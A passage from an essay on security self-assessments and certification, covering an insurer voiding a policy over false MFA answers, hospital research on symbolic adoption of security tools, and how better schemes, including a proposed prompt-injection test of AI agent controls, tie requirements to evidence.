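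All three figures are correlations, and well-run companies presumably rehearse more. But the improvement in the questions can be traced to evidence. If a form asked how many cases each vendor had tested, vendor A, with its 40 made-up CVs, would have to give a different answer from vendor D.

#### A false answer about multi-factor login

Insurers can also punish false answers, at least after an attack. In spring 2022 Travelers, an American insurer, sold a cyber policy to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company's president and the person responsible for its network security had signed a statement about its use of multi-factor authentication (MFA). In May criminals hit the company with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The insurer's investigators concluded that the company "only used MFA to protect its firewall", according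 to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy. By late August, both sides had asked the court to declare it void from the start, which left the manufacturer with no cover for the attack (Insurance Journal, 2022). Another insurer, Columbia, had earlier tried something similar against Cottage Health, a hospital group that had paid $4.125 million to settle a lawsuit over a data breach. Columbia relied partly on answers in the group's security self-assessment, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

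The Travelers case should make executives read the form before signing it, but litigation after an attack is a slow and patchy check on truthfulness. If 3% of policyholders suffer an attack each year, 97% of false answers will go unnoticed that year. Travelers knew that the manufacturer had suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020. Hackers had used an administrator's password, which is the kind of break-in that multi-factor login is meant to prevent. The manufacturer had told Travelers that it had since improved its security. An engineer could probably have checked that claim before the policy was sold in less time than the lawyers spent on the lawsuit.

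False or half-true answers also make the data less reliable. A company that uses multi-factor login only on its firewall might well tick "yes" in good faith. If many companies did this in Marsh McLennan's questionnaire, that could partly explain why no single question about multi-factor login predicted claims well.

### Hospitals that bought security tools

Research on American hospitals suggests that security tools can be in place and make little difference. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied data breaches and hospitals' investments in security technology. They expected hospitals with more security technology to have fewer breaches, but concluded that "the use of more IT security is not directly responsible for reducing breaches" (quoted in Mendoza College of Business, *Better hospital IT security doesn't mean fewer cyberattacks*, 2018).

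Their explanation builds on the kind of theory Meyer and Rowan started. A hospital adopts a tool substantively if it makes the tool part of its daily practice, so that what it tells outsiders about its security is accurate. It adopts symbolically if the purchase mostly serves to reassure regulators, patients or insurers. Tong, in *Paper Summary*, describes these as the ends of a scale and notes that the study links a hospital's position on it to the hospital's characteristics. The same spending on security works better in some institutional settings than in others.

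Averaging hospitals that use a tool properly with those that bought it for show could easily hide a real benefit. Suppose the tool prevents 4 breaches a year per 100 hospitals in the first group and none in the second. If a fifth of the hospitals that bought it use it properly, the average benefit is 0.8 breaches a year per 100 hospitals, which is hard to detect when breaches have so many other causes. A buyer would learn almost nothing by asking only whether a hospital has the tool, but could learn a good deal by asking how the hospital uses it.

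Hospitals may buy more security tools because they have had a breach or expect one, and better tools may reveal breaches that other hospitals never notice. Both would make security spending look less effective than it is. The researchers also could not assign hospitals to adopt symbolically or sincerely, so any characteristic that goes with symbolic adoption, as size might, could itself affect breaches. The study is more useful as a warning against counting tools than as a measure of the harm from symbolic adoption.

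### What the better schemes did differently

The schemes with useful requirements started from a specific problem that ordinary customers had. Cyber Essentials is meant to defend against an attacker on the internet using common tools, so Such and colleagues could take a random sample of known flaws and check which ones the controls would stop. They could not have done this with a form on which a vendor reports whether it "tests for harmful output". The Orange Book's higher classes were also specific, but they solved a problem that few customers had.

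Researchers could now run a similar exercise on AI agents by drawing 200 published prompt-injection attacks at random, choosing four agents that companies use, and checking which attacks still succeed once each control in a standard such as AIUC-1 is in place. They could improve on the Cyber Essentials study by carrying out the attacks on copies of the agents instead of judging on paper whether they would succeed. The results would show which controls belong in the standard, though they would not provide a pass mark.

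Insurance forms improved once someone recorded the answers alongside the losses. New York's bias audits are not linked to later outcomes in this way. Insurers of AI agents could link controls to losses, but they need many clients. Suppose 2% of policyholders make a claim in a typical year and a particular control halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an insurer needs about 2,300 clients with the control and another 2,300 without it. A young insurer with 100 clients would need decades to collect that much data, and the agents would have changed completely by then. Insurers could collect it much sooner by pooling their records, if they had asked the same questions.

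Some harms will also never lead to claims. A woman whom a hiring tool ranked too low usually never finds out, so she makes no claim that would count against the form used to approve the tool. Someone has to look for harms of this kind.

The Common Criteria's members eventually dropped the documents that had not helped. People also looked for flaws in products evaluated under the Orange Book, and could buy an evaluated operating system and attack it without asking anyone. But a hiring tool usually runs on its vendor's computers, so a researcher who wants to send it 2,000 pairs of CVs needs the consent of the vendor or an employer, or has to pose as 4,000 applicants.
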